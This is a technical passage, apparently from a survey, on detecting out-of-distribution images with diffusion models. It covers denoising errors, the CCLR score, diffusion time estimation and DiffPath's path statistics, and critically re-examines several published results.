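A noise prediction is also a guess at the clean image. Subtracting the predicted noise from $x_t$ and undoing the shrinking gives a reconstruction $\hat x_0$, whose error is proportional to the error in the noise:

$$e_t(x_0)=\frac{1}{\gamma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\lVert x_0-\hat x_0\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\gamma_t$ is the ratio of noise to signal that DDIM uses to measure progress. Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the factor $1/\gamma_t^2$ is about 10,000 at the first step and 0.00004 at the last.

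At the first step, the network receives a nearly perfect copy of the image, and tiny mistakes add a lot to the error. Missing a pixel by one grey level out of 255 adds about 0.6, while predicting no noise at all would add 1. With more noise, the fine detail disappears, and the error depends on how well the network can predict the layout and colours of the image. Near the last step, almost nothing of the image is left, so the best prediction is close to the average training image, and $e_t$ mostly measures how far the input is from that average.

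The Gaussian example from the previous section gives the errors exactly. Suppose that inliers have variance $v$ along some direction, and that an input has the value $x$ there. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and no shrinking, the ideal network's expected squared error along this direction is

$$\frac{v^2+\sigma^2x^2}{(v+\sigma^2)^2}.$$

Only the $x^2$ term depends on the input. Its multiplier, $\sigma^2/(v+\sigma^2)^2$, is largest when $\sigma^2=v$. Like the score norms, the denoising errors therefore respond most to the frequency bands of fine texture at low noise and to those of coarse structure at high noise.

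### Why simple images are easy to denoise

The formula also explains why the bound favours simple images. The error falls as $x^2$ falls, so at low noise an image with less fine detail than the inliers has a smaller error than they do. In a photograph of fur, the network must separate the noise from faint variations in the fur. On a plain surface nearly all the variation is noise, whatever the object, and photographs contain enough sky and blank wall for a network to learn this.

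*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) plots the average error against the timestep for four pairs of datasets.

| Network trained on | Outliers | Which images have the larger error |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Outliers |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | Outliers |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Inliers, at all timesteps |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Inliers at low noise, outliers at higher noise |

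At low noise, the simpler dataset of each pair has the smaller denoising error, even when the network was trained on the other one. The FashionMNIST network has a larger error on the unfamiliar digits than on clothes only at higher noise.

This explanation is older than diffusion-based detectors. *Input Complexity and Out-of-distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models* attributed the failure of likelihoods to the excessive influence of input complexity, and corrected for it with an offset computed by lossless compression. The problem is not limited to images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) tested diffusion likelihoods on protein families held out of training. The likelihoods ranked eight of nine datasets correctly, but made the ninth, which consisted of low-complexity interactions, look familiar. Adding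 statistics of the probability-flow path to the likelihood corrected this error.

### How the errors relate to score norms

For an ideal network, the denoising error and the length of the noise prediction are two parts of a fixed total. The prediction $\hat\epsilon=\mathbb{E}[\epsilon\mid x_t]$ is the average noise given $x_t$, so the remainder $\epsilon-\hat\epsilon$ averages to zero at every $x_t$. The product $\hat\epsilon\cdot(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$ therefore also averages to zero over the training distribution. Expanding the square of $\epsilon=\hat\epsilon+(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$ leaves

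$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2}_{=\,d}=\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\epsilon\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\rVert^2 .$$

As the noise grows, the squared length rises towards $d$ and the squared error falls towards zero. Knowing either one for the inliers as a whole determines the other.

This balance holds only on average, and only for data from the distribution the network learned. An outlier can break it in either direction. The next table gives averages along one fine direction for the Gaussian example, with inlier variance 0.01 and noise variance 0.0025.

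| Input | Squared noise prediction | Squared error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier (variance 0.01) | 0.200 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Smooth outlier (variance 0.001) | 0.056 | 0.656 | 0.712 |
| Rough outlier (variance 0.1) | 1.640 | 2.240 | 3.880 |

Both quantities are 0.144 lower for the smooth outlier than for the inlier, and 1.44 higher for the rough one. These differences match because, with Gaussian inliers, the squared noise prediction for a randomly noised image contains exactly the same $x^2$ term as the error, so the two statistics rank all images identically at any given noise level. For other data, they differ by an amount that depends on the second derivatives of the log density, averaged over the noise. A denoising error can therefore add information to a score norm only to the extent that the data are not Gaussian.

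A test on pooled predictions can miss differences between individual inputs. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, compared the noise predictions for familiar inputs with those for inputs perturbed by Gaussian noise. Both sets of predictions closely followed a standard normal distribution, with a skewness of 0.000 and an excess kurtosis of −0.009. If an ideal network's predictions on familiar data have a variance near 1, its error must be close to zero, so the comparison probably reflects high noise levels, where the network's input is mostly noise. As the paper notes, errors on individual inputs may still differ.

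### The complexity-corrected likelihood ratio

Goodier and Campbell used the low-noise errors as a correction. Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio (CCLR) begins with a partial bound that covers only the steps up to some threshold $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{<k}=\frac1k\sum_{t=0}^{k}w(t)\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\rVert_1,\qquad w(t)=0.5+\frac{t}{T}.$$

Setting $k=T$ gives the whole bound, $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$, and the ratio is

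$$\mathrm{CCLR}_{k/T}=\mathcal{L}^{<k}-\mathcal{L}^{<T}.$$

The score is a difference because both terms stand for negative log likelihoods, and subtracting logarithms corresponds to dividing likelihoods. High values count as familiar, so the novelty score is the same difference with the sign reversed, $\mathcal{L}^{<T}-\mathcal{L}^{<k}$. It is high for an image whose error over all steps is large relative to its error at low noise.

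One difference between the formula and the true likelihood bound is that the formula adds up absolute errors (the L1 loss) instead of squared ones, in both training and testing. Goodier and Campbell chose the L1 loss because earlier work had found that it made training more stable and samples less diverse, and they wanted a model that stays close to its training data. A network trained on absolute errors learns the median of the possible noise values in each pixel instead of the mean, so its output is no longer exactly a rescaled score.

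$\mathcal{L}^{<T}$ also weights the steps differently from the true bound. Its weights rise linearly from 0.5 to 1.5 to reduce the influence of the low-noise steps, which the true bound's weights increase. $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$ is therefore less exposed to the complexity problem than a real likelihood, even without the subtraction.

The novelty score takes several hundred network evaluations per image:

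1. Make 100 copies of the image and give them evenly spaced timesteps from 0 to $T=1000$.
2. Add noise to each copy, run the network, and average the weighted errors. This gives $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$.
3. Repeat the pass $T/k$ times with fresh noise. For $k=T/5$, this means five passes, which produce about 100 errors below the threshold, as many as the whole bound uses in total.
4. At each timestep, combine the errors from the repeated passes by taking the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Keep the timesteps below $k$ and average them with their weights. This gives $\mathcal{L}^{<k}$.
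5. Subtract $\mathcal{L}^{<k}$ from $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$.

If the repeated errors are nearly equal, step 4 gives their average plus a constant that does not affect the ranking of images. If they vary, the result shifts from the average towards the largest error. The procedure needs 600 network evaluations per image for $k=T/5$ and 2,100 for $k=T/20$, compared with ten for MSMA.

Goodier and Campbell interpret the partial bound as the background model of the earlier likelihood-ratio method, with the low-noise steps of a single network replacing a second network. The analogy is loose because $\mathcal{L}^{<k}$ and $\mathcal{L}^{<T}$ are each averaged over their own range, so subtracting one from the other leaves the low-noise steps in the result with their sign reversed. If they were plain sums, those steps would cancel. For $k=T/5$, and ignoring the logarithm in step 4, each error above the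 threshold raises the novelty score by its weight, while each error below it lowers the score by four times its weight. CCLR therefore gives a higher novelty score to images that are easier to denoise at low noise.

Goodier and Campbell trained one network on FashionMNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and tested them on 1,000 random images from each test set. They obtained these AUROCs:

| Inliers against outliers | Whole bound | $k/T=1/2$ | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
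|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.947 |

The perfect separation of FashionMNIST from MNIST agrees with the loss curves, where the digits have smaller errors than the clothes at low noise and larger errors at high noise. Both differences raise the digits' novelty scores. MSMA reached at most 0.826 on this pair, but its best result on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 0.991, is higher than CCLR's 0.964. The threshold matters little, and $k=T/3$ works well for both pairs. With samples of this size, an AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.005, so most of the differences along the second row are small.

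In both tests the outliers are simpler than the inliers, which is the case CCLR is built for. A grainy image would mainly raise the low-noise errors, so the subtraction would make it look more familiar. Goodier and Campbell report no AUROC for the opposite tasks, such as SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the whole bound already works well and the correction could make detection worse.

### A baseline that contradicts the loss curves

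The AUROC of 0.941 for the whole bound is hard to reconcile with the loss curves from the same paper. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the errors are larger on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN at every timestep, so any average of them with positive weights must also be larger on CIFAR-10. If a high loss counts as novel, most SVHN images should look more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC should be well below 0.5.

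Average errors do not fully determine an AUROC. A few CIFAR-10 images with very large errors could raise the CIFAR-10 average above the SVHN average, even if nearly all the other CIFAR-10 images had smaller errors than the SVHN images. But this would have to happen at every timestep, which is unlikely.

The evaluation may have treated a high loss as a sign of familiarity, which would explain the discrepancy. The correct AUROC for the likelihood rule would then be 1 − 0.941 = 0.059, close to the 0.091 of Heng and colleagues and in line with the 0.193 that Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Resultant* for their own diffusion model. This mistake would be easy to make because CCLR is high for familiar images while the raw loss is high for unfamiliar ones, so code written for CCLR would reverse the result for the whole bound unless someone changed the sign.

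FashionMNIST against MNIST is a weaker check because the loss curves cross, which makes them compatible with either direction. Reversing the direction of the 0.784 result gives 0.216, near the 0.180 that Li, Wang and colleagues found for that pair.

The reversal is an inference from the curves and definitions, and only the evaluation code could confirm it. The CCLR results do not depend on it, because they fit the curves if the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is wide enough at low noise. If the inference is right, the correction raises the AUROC on this pair to 0.964 from 0.059 rather than from 0.941, a much larger improvement than the published comparison suggests.

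### Estimating and correcting the whole bound

Later work has also tried to improve the bound as a whole. Li, Basri and Kluger (2025), in *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-Preserving Maps*, split each image into a coarse version and the detail missing from it, with a separate network for each. They chose splits that leave volumes unchanged, so the log likelihoods of the parts add up to that of the image. For detection, they estimated the sum over timesteps from 20 random samples. More samples improved detection further, but they used 20 to limit running time.

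Their novelty score was the typicality test on single images, which flags likelihoods that are either unusually high or unusually low. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the better of their two models reached an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary diffusion model. It also needed fewer bits per pixel value to encode CIFAR-10 images, 2.35 against 2.49. A better density model helped, but its AUROC is still far below those of CCLR and MSMA, which keep the noise levels separate.

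Li, Wang and colleagues instead corrected the bound of an existing model. They used a latent diffusion model, which adds noise to a compressed code of the image, with only ten steps. Their first correction replaces the model's own distribution at each step with one that a small recurrent network fits to the codes of inliers. The second adds a bonus to the log likelihood, based on how many elementary patterns are needed to rebuild the image to a set accuracy. The bonus is largest for images near a reference level of complexity set on the inliers, and smaller for simpler or more complex images.

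| Version of the bound | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| Refitted distributions | 0.809 | 0.430 |
| Complexity bonus | 0.347 | 0.889 |
| Both corrections | 0.859 | 0.950 |

All four versions score 0.999 when the datasets are swapped so that the outliers are the more complex images. The bonus accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, as expected if complexity is the problem. It contributes much less on FashionMNIST against MNIST, where the refitted distributions matter more. Complexity may therefore not be the only problem with the bound, although a crude measure of complexity could also understate its effect.

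Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead kept only the error at the noisiest step. Their diffusion model works on an image classifier's features rather than on pixels. It predicts the noise conditioned on each of the classifier's most probable classes in turn. A softmax turns the negated errors into probabilities, and the largest probability is the familiarity score. At this noise level, an ideal network's best guess of the clean features is close to the class average. The method therefore roughly tests whether the input is clearly closer to one class average than to the others.

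They found this more stable than the likelihood in the same feature space, though the likelihood also did fairly well there. It scored 0.869 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with the 0.521 that Heng and colleagues report for pixels. However, the classifier learned its features from labelled images, so neither feature-space result is unsupervised.

### An input's apparent diffusion time

*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2023) compares noise levels by estimating which one best explains the input, a method it calls diffusion time estimation. The method treats a test input as if it were a familiar one with noise added, and estimates how much noise that would take. Inputs far from the familiar data need more noise and so get later diffusion times.

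With a single data point at the origin and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the density of an input $x$ is Gaussian. If all variances are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\sigma^2\mid x)\;\propto\;\sigma^{-d}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is an inverse gamma distribution with shape $d/2-1$ and scale $\lVert x\rVert^2/2$. It peaks at $\sigma^2=\lVert x\rVert^2/d$, the variance at which noise typically moves a point as far as $x$ is from the origin. With a whole dataset, the density becomes a sum of Gaussians, one for each data point. At low noise, the nearest point's term dominates this sum, so the distance from $x$ to that point can replace $\lVert x\rVert$. For example, a 32 by 32 pixel colour image at distance 10 from its nearest neighbour has an apparent noise variance of 100/3072, or a standard deviation of about 0.18.

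Averaging the squared distances to several neighbours works better in practice. The estimate is then a rescaled nearest-neighbour distance, so it gives the same ranking as that classical method. The calculation no longer uses the diffusion model, only the idea of adding noise.

A neural network makes the estimate faster on large datasets. It learns to predict the timestep from familiar samples with random amounts of noise added. One version predicts the scale of the inverse gamma distribution. Another divides the timesteps into bins and predicts a probability for each, which gave less biased estimates. The network does not need to learn denoising, and a test input takes one evaluation.

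On ADBench, again with only normal samples for training, the network outperformed every other method tested except nearest neighbours. It also outperformed a diffusion model that noised each input to a quarter of the maximum timestep, denoised it and measured the change, and it was orders of magnitude faster than that model. However, the network was trained only on noised versions of familiar data, so the time it estimates for a clean picture of something unfamiliar depends on how it extrapolates.

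Distances between raw images also depend on image complexity. If the pixel values of a dataset have total variance $V$, the squared distance between two random images averages $2V$, but the squared distance from the average image to a random one averages $V$. A nearly blank image close to that average can therefore seem more familiar than a real photograph. This may partly explain why diffusion time estimation, nearest neighbours and diffusion-based reconstruction all did better on features from pretrained networks than on raw pixels, in tests that included CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

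## Speed and curvature of the path from image to noise

MSMA and CCLR test an image at each noise level separately. A detector can also follow the image along its probability-flow path and measure how fast the image moves and how its motion changes. Heng and colleagues built a detector called DiffPath on this idea. They wanted one diffusion model to work for many inlier sets, so the model's base dataset is usually not the inlier set. Most of their results come from one model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, and another trained on CelebA.

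### DiffPath step by step

1. Run DDIM inversion on every image in the inlier set, usually in ten steps, and keep the noise predictions.
2. Subtract each noise prediction from the next one and divide by the time between them. Write $\dot\epsilon_t$ for the result.
3. Reduce the noise predictions and their differences to one number or to six.
4. Fit a density to these numbers over the inlier set and use it to score test images.

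The two basic statistics are the speed $S$ and the path curvature $C$:

$$S=\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2},\qquad C=\sqrt{\sum_t \lVert\dot\epsilon_t\rVert^2}.$$

The one-dimensional version, DiffPath-1D, uses only $C$. The six-dimensional version, DiffPath-6D, uses sums of powers. Writing $\langle u\rangle_p=\sum_i u_i^{\,p}$ for the sum of the $p$-th powers of a vector's components, its six numbers are

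$$\sum_t\langle\epsilon_t\rangle_1,\quad \sum_t\langle\epsilon_t\rangle_2,\quad \sum_t\langle\epsilon_t\rangle_3,\quad \sum_t\langle\dot\epsilon_t\rangle_1,\quad \sum_t\langle\dot\epsilon_t\rangle_2,\quad \sum_t\langle\dot\epsilon_t\rangle_3 .$$

The two sums of squares are $S^2$ and $C^2$. The first and third powers keep the signs of the components, which a length discards.

Unlike MSMA, both versions add up the values from all the noise levels, so an unusually large value at one level can cancel an unusually small one at another. But the method is fast. On one graphics card, a step took about 0.25 seconds for 256 images of 32 by 32 pixels, so ten steps take about 10 milliseconds per image.

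### What the second statistic measures

In DDIM's rescaled coordinates, the path obeys $d\bar x/d\gamma=\epsilon_\theta$. The noise prediction is the velocity, and the ratio of noise to signal, $\gamma$, serves as the clock. A Taylor expansion of one step of size $h$ gives

$$\bar x_{t'}=\bar x_t+h\,\epsilon_\theta+\tfrac12h^2\,\frac{d\epsilon_\theta}{d\gamma}+\dots$$

Heng and colleagues took this expansion from *GENIE* (2022), a method for generating images in fewer steps. GENIE trains a small network to predict the derivative in the third term, so that each step can include that term. DDIM leaves it out, so the path curvature is large for images whose paths DDIM approximates poorly.

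The derivative of the noise prediction along the path has two sources, because the image moves and the noise level changes. The first involves the Jacobian of the network, which contains the second derivatives of the log density. Heng and colleagues say that they compute only the second and leave the full derivative to future work. But their formula is

$$\dot\epsilon_t=\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_{t+\Delta t},\,t+\Delta t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\Delta t},$$

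where both the image and the time change between the two evaluations. As the steps shrink, this quotient approaches the total derivative, including the part due to the image's movement. Heng and colleagues also write it as a total derivative in their conference slides.

With ten steps, the quotient is a rough estimate of any derivative. The models have 4,000 timesteps, so each difference spans about 400 of them. It is easier to see what the statistic contains by expanding the square of one difference:

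$$\lVert\epsilon_{k+1}-\epsilon_k\rVert^2=\lVert\epsilon_{k+1}\rVert^2+\lVert\epsilon_k\rVert^2-2\,\epsilon_k\cdot\epsilon_{k+1}.$$

The first two terms are squared lengths, which are already used to compute the speed. Only the last term is new, and it measures how well the noise predictions at neighbouring noise levels agree.

The Gaussian example from the previous sections suggests why this might help. Suppose that the model's data have variance $v$ along some direction. The path then multiplies an image's value $x_0$ along that direction by $\sqrt{(v+\gamma^2)/v}$, and differentiating once and twice with respect to $\gamma$ gives the squared speed and squared path curvature:

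$$\frac{\gamma^2x_0^2}{v\,(v+\gamma^2)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{v\,x_0^2}{(v+\gamma^2)^3}.$$

The table shows their average values for inliers at noise variance $\gamma^2=0.01$. It gives the squared path curvature as a fraction of its highest value over all $v$.

| Variance of the direction | Squared speed | Squared path curvature, relative to peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (much finer than the noise) | 0.990 | 0.001 |
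| 0.01 (same as the noise) | 0.500 | 0.844 |
| 1 (much coarser than the noise) | 0.010 | 0.066 |

At a given noise level, every direction with less variance than the noise contributes almost fully to the speed, so the finest texture counts at nearly every step. The path curvature responds mainly to directions whose variance $v$ is close to that of the noise, and its response peaks at $v=2\gamma^2$. The curvature at each step therefore measures a different band of variances, although adding up the steps mixes the bands.

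### From a divergence to a difference in lengths

Heng and colleagues justify the speed statistic with a theorem about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of $\psi_0$ from $\phi_0$ is the average of $\log(\phi_0/\psi_0)$ over samples from $\phi_0$, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Let $\phi_t$ and $\psi_t$ be the distributions after noising, with ideal noise predictions $\epsilon_\phi$ and $\epsilon_\psi$. In its correct form, the theorem is

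$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\phi_0\Vert\psi_0)=\frac12\int_0^T\frac{g(t)^2}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\phi_t}\lVert\epsilon_\phi(x,t)-\epsilon_\psi(x,t)\rVert^2\,dt+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\phi_T\Vert\psi_T).$$

The last term is practically zero, because both distributions end as the same Gaussian noise.

The published formula has $\sigma_t$ in the denominator where it should have $\sigma_t^2$. The proof multiplies a difference between velocities by a difference between scores. Each contains a factor of $1/\sigma_t$, but the published formula keeps only one. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021), whose proof Heng and colleagues adapted, gives squared score differences the weight $g(t)^2$. Since the noise prediction is $-\sigma_t$ times the score, this also implies division by $\sigma_t^2$. For two Gaussians with unit variance, the KL divergence is half the squared distance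 between their means. The corrected formula gives this value, while the published one gives a third of the squared distance. The error does not affect DiffPath's results, since the detector gives all steps the same weight.

The theorem also requires exact scores. With a learned network, the density that the path equation produces has its own score, which may differ from the network's output. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) shows that the KL divergence then depends on that score as well.

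A bigger problem is the step from vectors to lengths. Heng and colleagues conclude that as the KL divergence grows, the difference between the norms of the scores should grow too. But the theorem concerns the length of a difference, not a difference between lengths. The vectors $(3,4)$ and $(-3,-4)$ are 10 units apart, and both have length 5. In general,

$$\bigl|\,\lVert u\rVert-\lVert w\rVert\,\bigr|\le\lVert u-w\rVert ,$$

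so two noise predictions that are close together must have similar lengths, but two that are far apart need not have different ones. The theorem thus supports treating different lengths as evidence of different distributions. It gives no assurance that different distributions will have different lengths. Later work has repeated the stronger reading. *DOSE3* (2025), a detector for the trajectories of moving objects, cites the result as showing that the norm of the noise prediction correlates with the divergence between distributions, and uses three of DiffPath's six sums on that basis.

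### One network in place of two

The theorem compares two noise predictors, one for each distribution, but an unsupervised detector has no model of the outliers. Heng and colleagues therefore use one network for both distributions. To support this, they show that DDIM inversion with an ImageNet or CelebA model turns images from datasets it was not trained on into nearly Gaussian noise, though visible traces of the original sometimes remain.

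This can be true only approximately. Running the path equation backwards from Gaussian noise produces a single distribution, so if one model mapped both CIFAR-10 and SVHN exactly to Gaussian noise, the two datasets would have the same distribution. Detection is therefore possible partly because the mapping is imperfect. In the Gaussian example, the smooth outlier still has too little energy in its fine directions when it reaches the noise end of the path.

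The theorem also does not apply to a comparison made with one network. The theorem compares two functions at the same points, whereas DiffPath evaluates one function at different points. A network trained on a mixture of two datasets could approximate each dataset's score near that dataset's own images, but DiffPath would still not measure how far the two scores differ at the same image, which the KL divergence depends on.

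Heng and colleagues offer a second justification based on optimal transport, the map that turns one distribution into another with the smallest average squared movement. They treat the path from data to noise as an optimal transport path, so that the speed and path curvature describe its derivatives. They rely on *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022), which proved that the path is optimal for Gaussian data and found numerically that it is optimal, up to negligible errors, for a wide range of synthetic distributions. However, *The flow map of the Fokker-Planck equation does not provide optimal transport* (Lavenant and Santambrogio, 2022) proved that this does not hold in general. DiffPath does not depend on this claim, since two optimal transport paths can have the same speed.

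### The Gaussian example

Heng and colleagues illustrate their argument with Gaussians that have unit variance and different means. With a constant noise rate $\beta=2$, the mean $a$ shrinks to $ae^{-t}$ by time $t$, and the path equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-a\,e^{-t},\qquad x_t=x_0-a\,(1-e^{-t}).$$

The first and second derivatives both have length $\lVert a\rVert e^{-t}$. The paper concludes that the statistics separate two such Gaussians better as their means move apart. But these lengths depend only on each mean's distance from the origin, so Gaussians centred on $(5,0)$ and $(-5,0)$ have identical statistics even though they are 10 units apart.

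The example also shows that path curvature differs from geometric curvature. Every image moves in a straight line, so its path has no geometric curvature, but the second derivative is nonzero because the image slows down.

The example differs from the detector in two further ways. It gives each Gaussian its own model, and it measures $dx/dt$, whereas DiffPath measures the noise prediction. If the base dataset is a Gaussian with mean $c$ and unit variance, the noise prediction along the path is

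$$\epsilon_t=\sigma_t\,(x_0-c).$$

The table compares the two quantities for an image $x_0$ drawn from a Gaussian with mean $a$.

| Quantity | Each Gaussian has its own model | One model, with mean $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of $dx/dt$ | $\lVert a\rVert e^{-t}$ | $\lVert c\rVert e^{-t}$ for every image |
| Length of the noise prediction | $\sigma_t\lVert x_0-a\rVert$, with the same distribution whatever $a$ is | $\sigma_t\lVert x_0-c\rVert$ |

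DiffPath's speed could not distinguish any of these Gaussians from one another if it used separate models. With one model, it measures how far the image is from the centre of the base dataset, and so does the path curvature, up to a factor that depends only on time. At least in this example, the single network is therefore essential to the method rather than a substitute for separate models. The method still cannot distinguish inliers from outliers at the same distance from $c$, such as Gaussians with means $a$ and $-a$ when $c=0$.

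Heng and colleagues found this blind spot in images too. They used CIFAR-10 images as the inliers and their photographic negatives as the outliers, reversing the sign of every pixel value. DiffPath-1D had an AUROC of exactly 0.500. If a negative image follows the mirror image of the original's path, its noise predictions have opposite signs but the same lengths. DiffPath-6D scored 0.994 because its odd powers change sign along with the noise predictions. This works only because those odd powers are not spread evenly around zero for ordinary photographs. If they were, reversing their signs would leave their distribution unchanged.

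### DiffPath's results

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the ImageNet model had an AUROC of 0.856 using speed and 0.965 using path curvature, though it had trained on neither dataset. The next table compares the two versions of DiffPath on eight of the twelve tasks. Both image sets in each task went through the same resizing, because otherwise a difference in blur would have distinguished them.

| Inliers against outliers | ImageNet model, 1D | ImageNet model, 6D | CelebA model, 1D | CelebA model, 6D |
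|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.965 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.394 | 0.502 | 0.811 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.590 |
| CIFAR-10 against Textures | 0.685 | 0.841 | 0.688 | 0.923 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.939 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.986 | 0.964 | 0.690 | 0.979 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
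| CelebA against SVHN | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.666 | 1.000 |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.822 | 0.931 |

The six-dimensional version does better on average, and Heng and colleagues recommend it for general use. Its advantage is largest with the CelebA model, where it raises scores on the two tasks that pair faces with house numbers from below 0.7 to almost 1. But it does worse on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with both models. The six-dimensional version also replaces the kernel density estimate with a mixture of Gaussians, whose settings they chose in a sweep, so the extra statistics may account for only part of the gain.

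A two-sided rule can also do worse than chance, as the 0.394 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA shows. A kernel density estimate treats values near the inliers' peak as the most familiar. If the CelebA values cluster near that peak while the CIFAR-10 values spread more widely, the faces will look more familiar than the inliers.

Heng and colleagues also varied the number of DDIM steps, using the 6D version and the CelebA model.

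| Steps | Average of twelve tasks | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | SVHN against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.928 | 0.940 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.939 | 0.897 | 0.979 |
| 25 | 0.919 | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.910 | 0.853 | 0.831 | 0.996 |

Average AUROC falls slightly after ten steps, and the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 falls by ten points between 5 and 50 steps, even though more steps follow the path more closely and estimate its derivatives more accurately. If detection depended mainly on accurate derivatives, AUROC should rise with the number of steps. Heng and colleagues suggest that combining several statistics makes the accuracy of the derivative less important, which could explain a flat result but not such a large decline. DiffPath is better understood as a summary of a few noise predictions at widely spaced noise levels than as a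 measurement of the path's true shape.

Comparisons with MSMA do not show a clear benefit from following the path. In Heng and colleagues' experiments, MSMA averaged 0.945 over the twelve tasks and DiffPath-6D averaged 0.931, both with ten evaluations per image, but MSMA had the advantage of a separate model for each inlier set. Rouzoumka and colleagues removed that difference by running their own implementations of both methods on the same networks, again on twelve tasks.

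| Shared network | MSMA | DiffPath |
|---|---|---|
| Improved-diffusion design, trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.792 | 0.778 |
| EDM design, trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Improved-diffusion design, trained on CelebA | 0.881 | 0.829 |
| EDM design, trained on CelebA | 0.790 | 0.776 |

MSMA has the higher average in every row, though by only 0.4 to 1.4 points in three of them. Most of the averages for both methods are well below the published ones, so implementation details matter more here than the choice between the two statistics.

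### Medical images in five steps

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, adapted DiffPath to medical images and reduced it to five steps. Their statistic adds a speed term to a path-curvature term,

$$\Bigl\lVert\sum_{t}\epsilon_t\Bigr\rVert_p^{\,p}+\Bigl\lVert\sum_{t}\dot\epsilon_t\Bigr\rVert_p^{\,p},\qquad p=3,$$

and a kernel density estimate fitted to inliers turns it into a novelty score. They repeat the theorem with its misprinted weight.

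The formula resembles DiffPath's, but here the sums are inside the norms. With equal time steps, the intermediate noise predictions in the second term cancel, leaving only the last prediction minus the first. As printed, the term therefore depends only on the overall change in the prediction, not on any bends in between.

Abdi and colleagues tested the method on six collections, including blood cells, skin lesions, colon tissue and chest X-rays. In the near-OOD tasks, the outliers were classes left out of the same collection, such as diseased cases when the inliers were healthy. In the far-OOD tasks, they came from the other collections. The researchers used a model trained on colon tissue for the colour images and one trained on microscope images of kidney cells for the greyscale ones. Their method's average AUROC was 0.833 for near-OOD and 0.937 for far-OOD, using five evaluations and 55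 milliseconds per image. A diffusion model that reconstructs a healthy version of the image and measures the change reached 0.758 and 0.774, using 100 evaluations and 940 milliseconds.

The strongest competitor was an energy-based model, a network that assigns low energy to familiar images, which was trained with additional synthetic outliers. Its published results cover only four of the six collections. On those four, it averages 0.798 for near-OOD and 0.979 for far-OOD, while the path method averages 0.809 and 0.978, so the two are about equal. The path method uses no synthetic outliers. The experiments do not test the path method's two terms separately, so they do not show whether the path-curvature term contributes anything.

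### Eighteen path features for molecules

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* measures the path in much more detail. Its inputs are three-dimensional structures of a protein with a small molecule, the ligand, bound to it. A diffusion model trained on 10,510 such complexes carries each one to noise and records the log likelihood and 18 features of the path, including these:

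- **Tortuosity**, which measures how far the path strays from a direct route.
- **Acceleration**, the change in velocity from step to step, averaged over the path.
- **Spikiness**, which is high when the movement comes in bursts.
- **A Lipschitz estimate**, which measures how much the velocity differs between nearby points.
- **Coupling**, which measures how closely changes in the atoms' positions go together with changes in their chemical types.

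Tortuosity responds to detours and not to braking, so it is closer to geometric curvature than DiffPath's second derivative is.

The detector reduces the 19 numbers to 15 principal components, fits one kernel density estimate to familiar complexes and another to unfamiliar ones, and uses the log ratio of the two densities as the novelty score. The detector is supervised, because for each test its second density estimate is fitted to other complexes from the same outlier set. The paper calls the whole framework unsupervised, but that is true only of the diffusion model.

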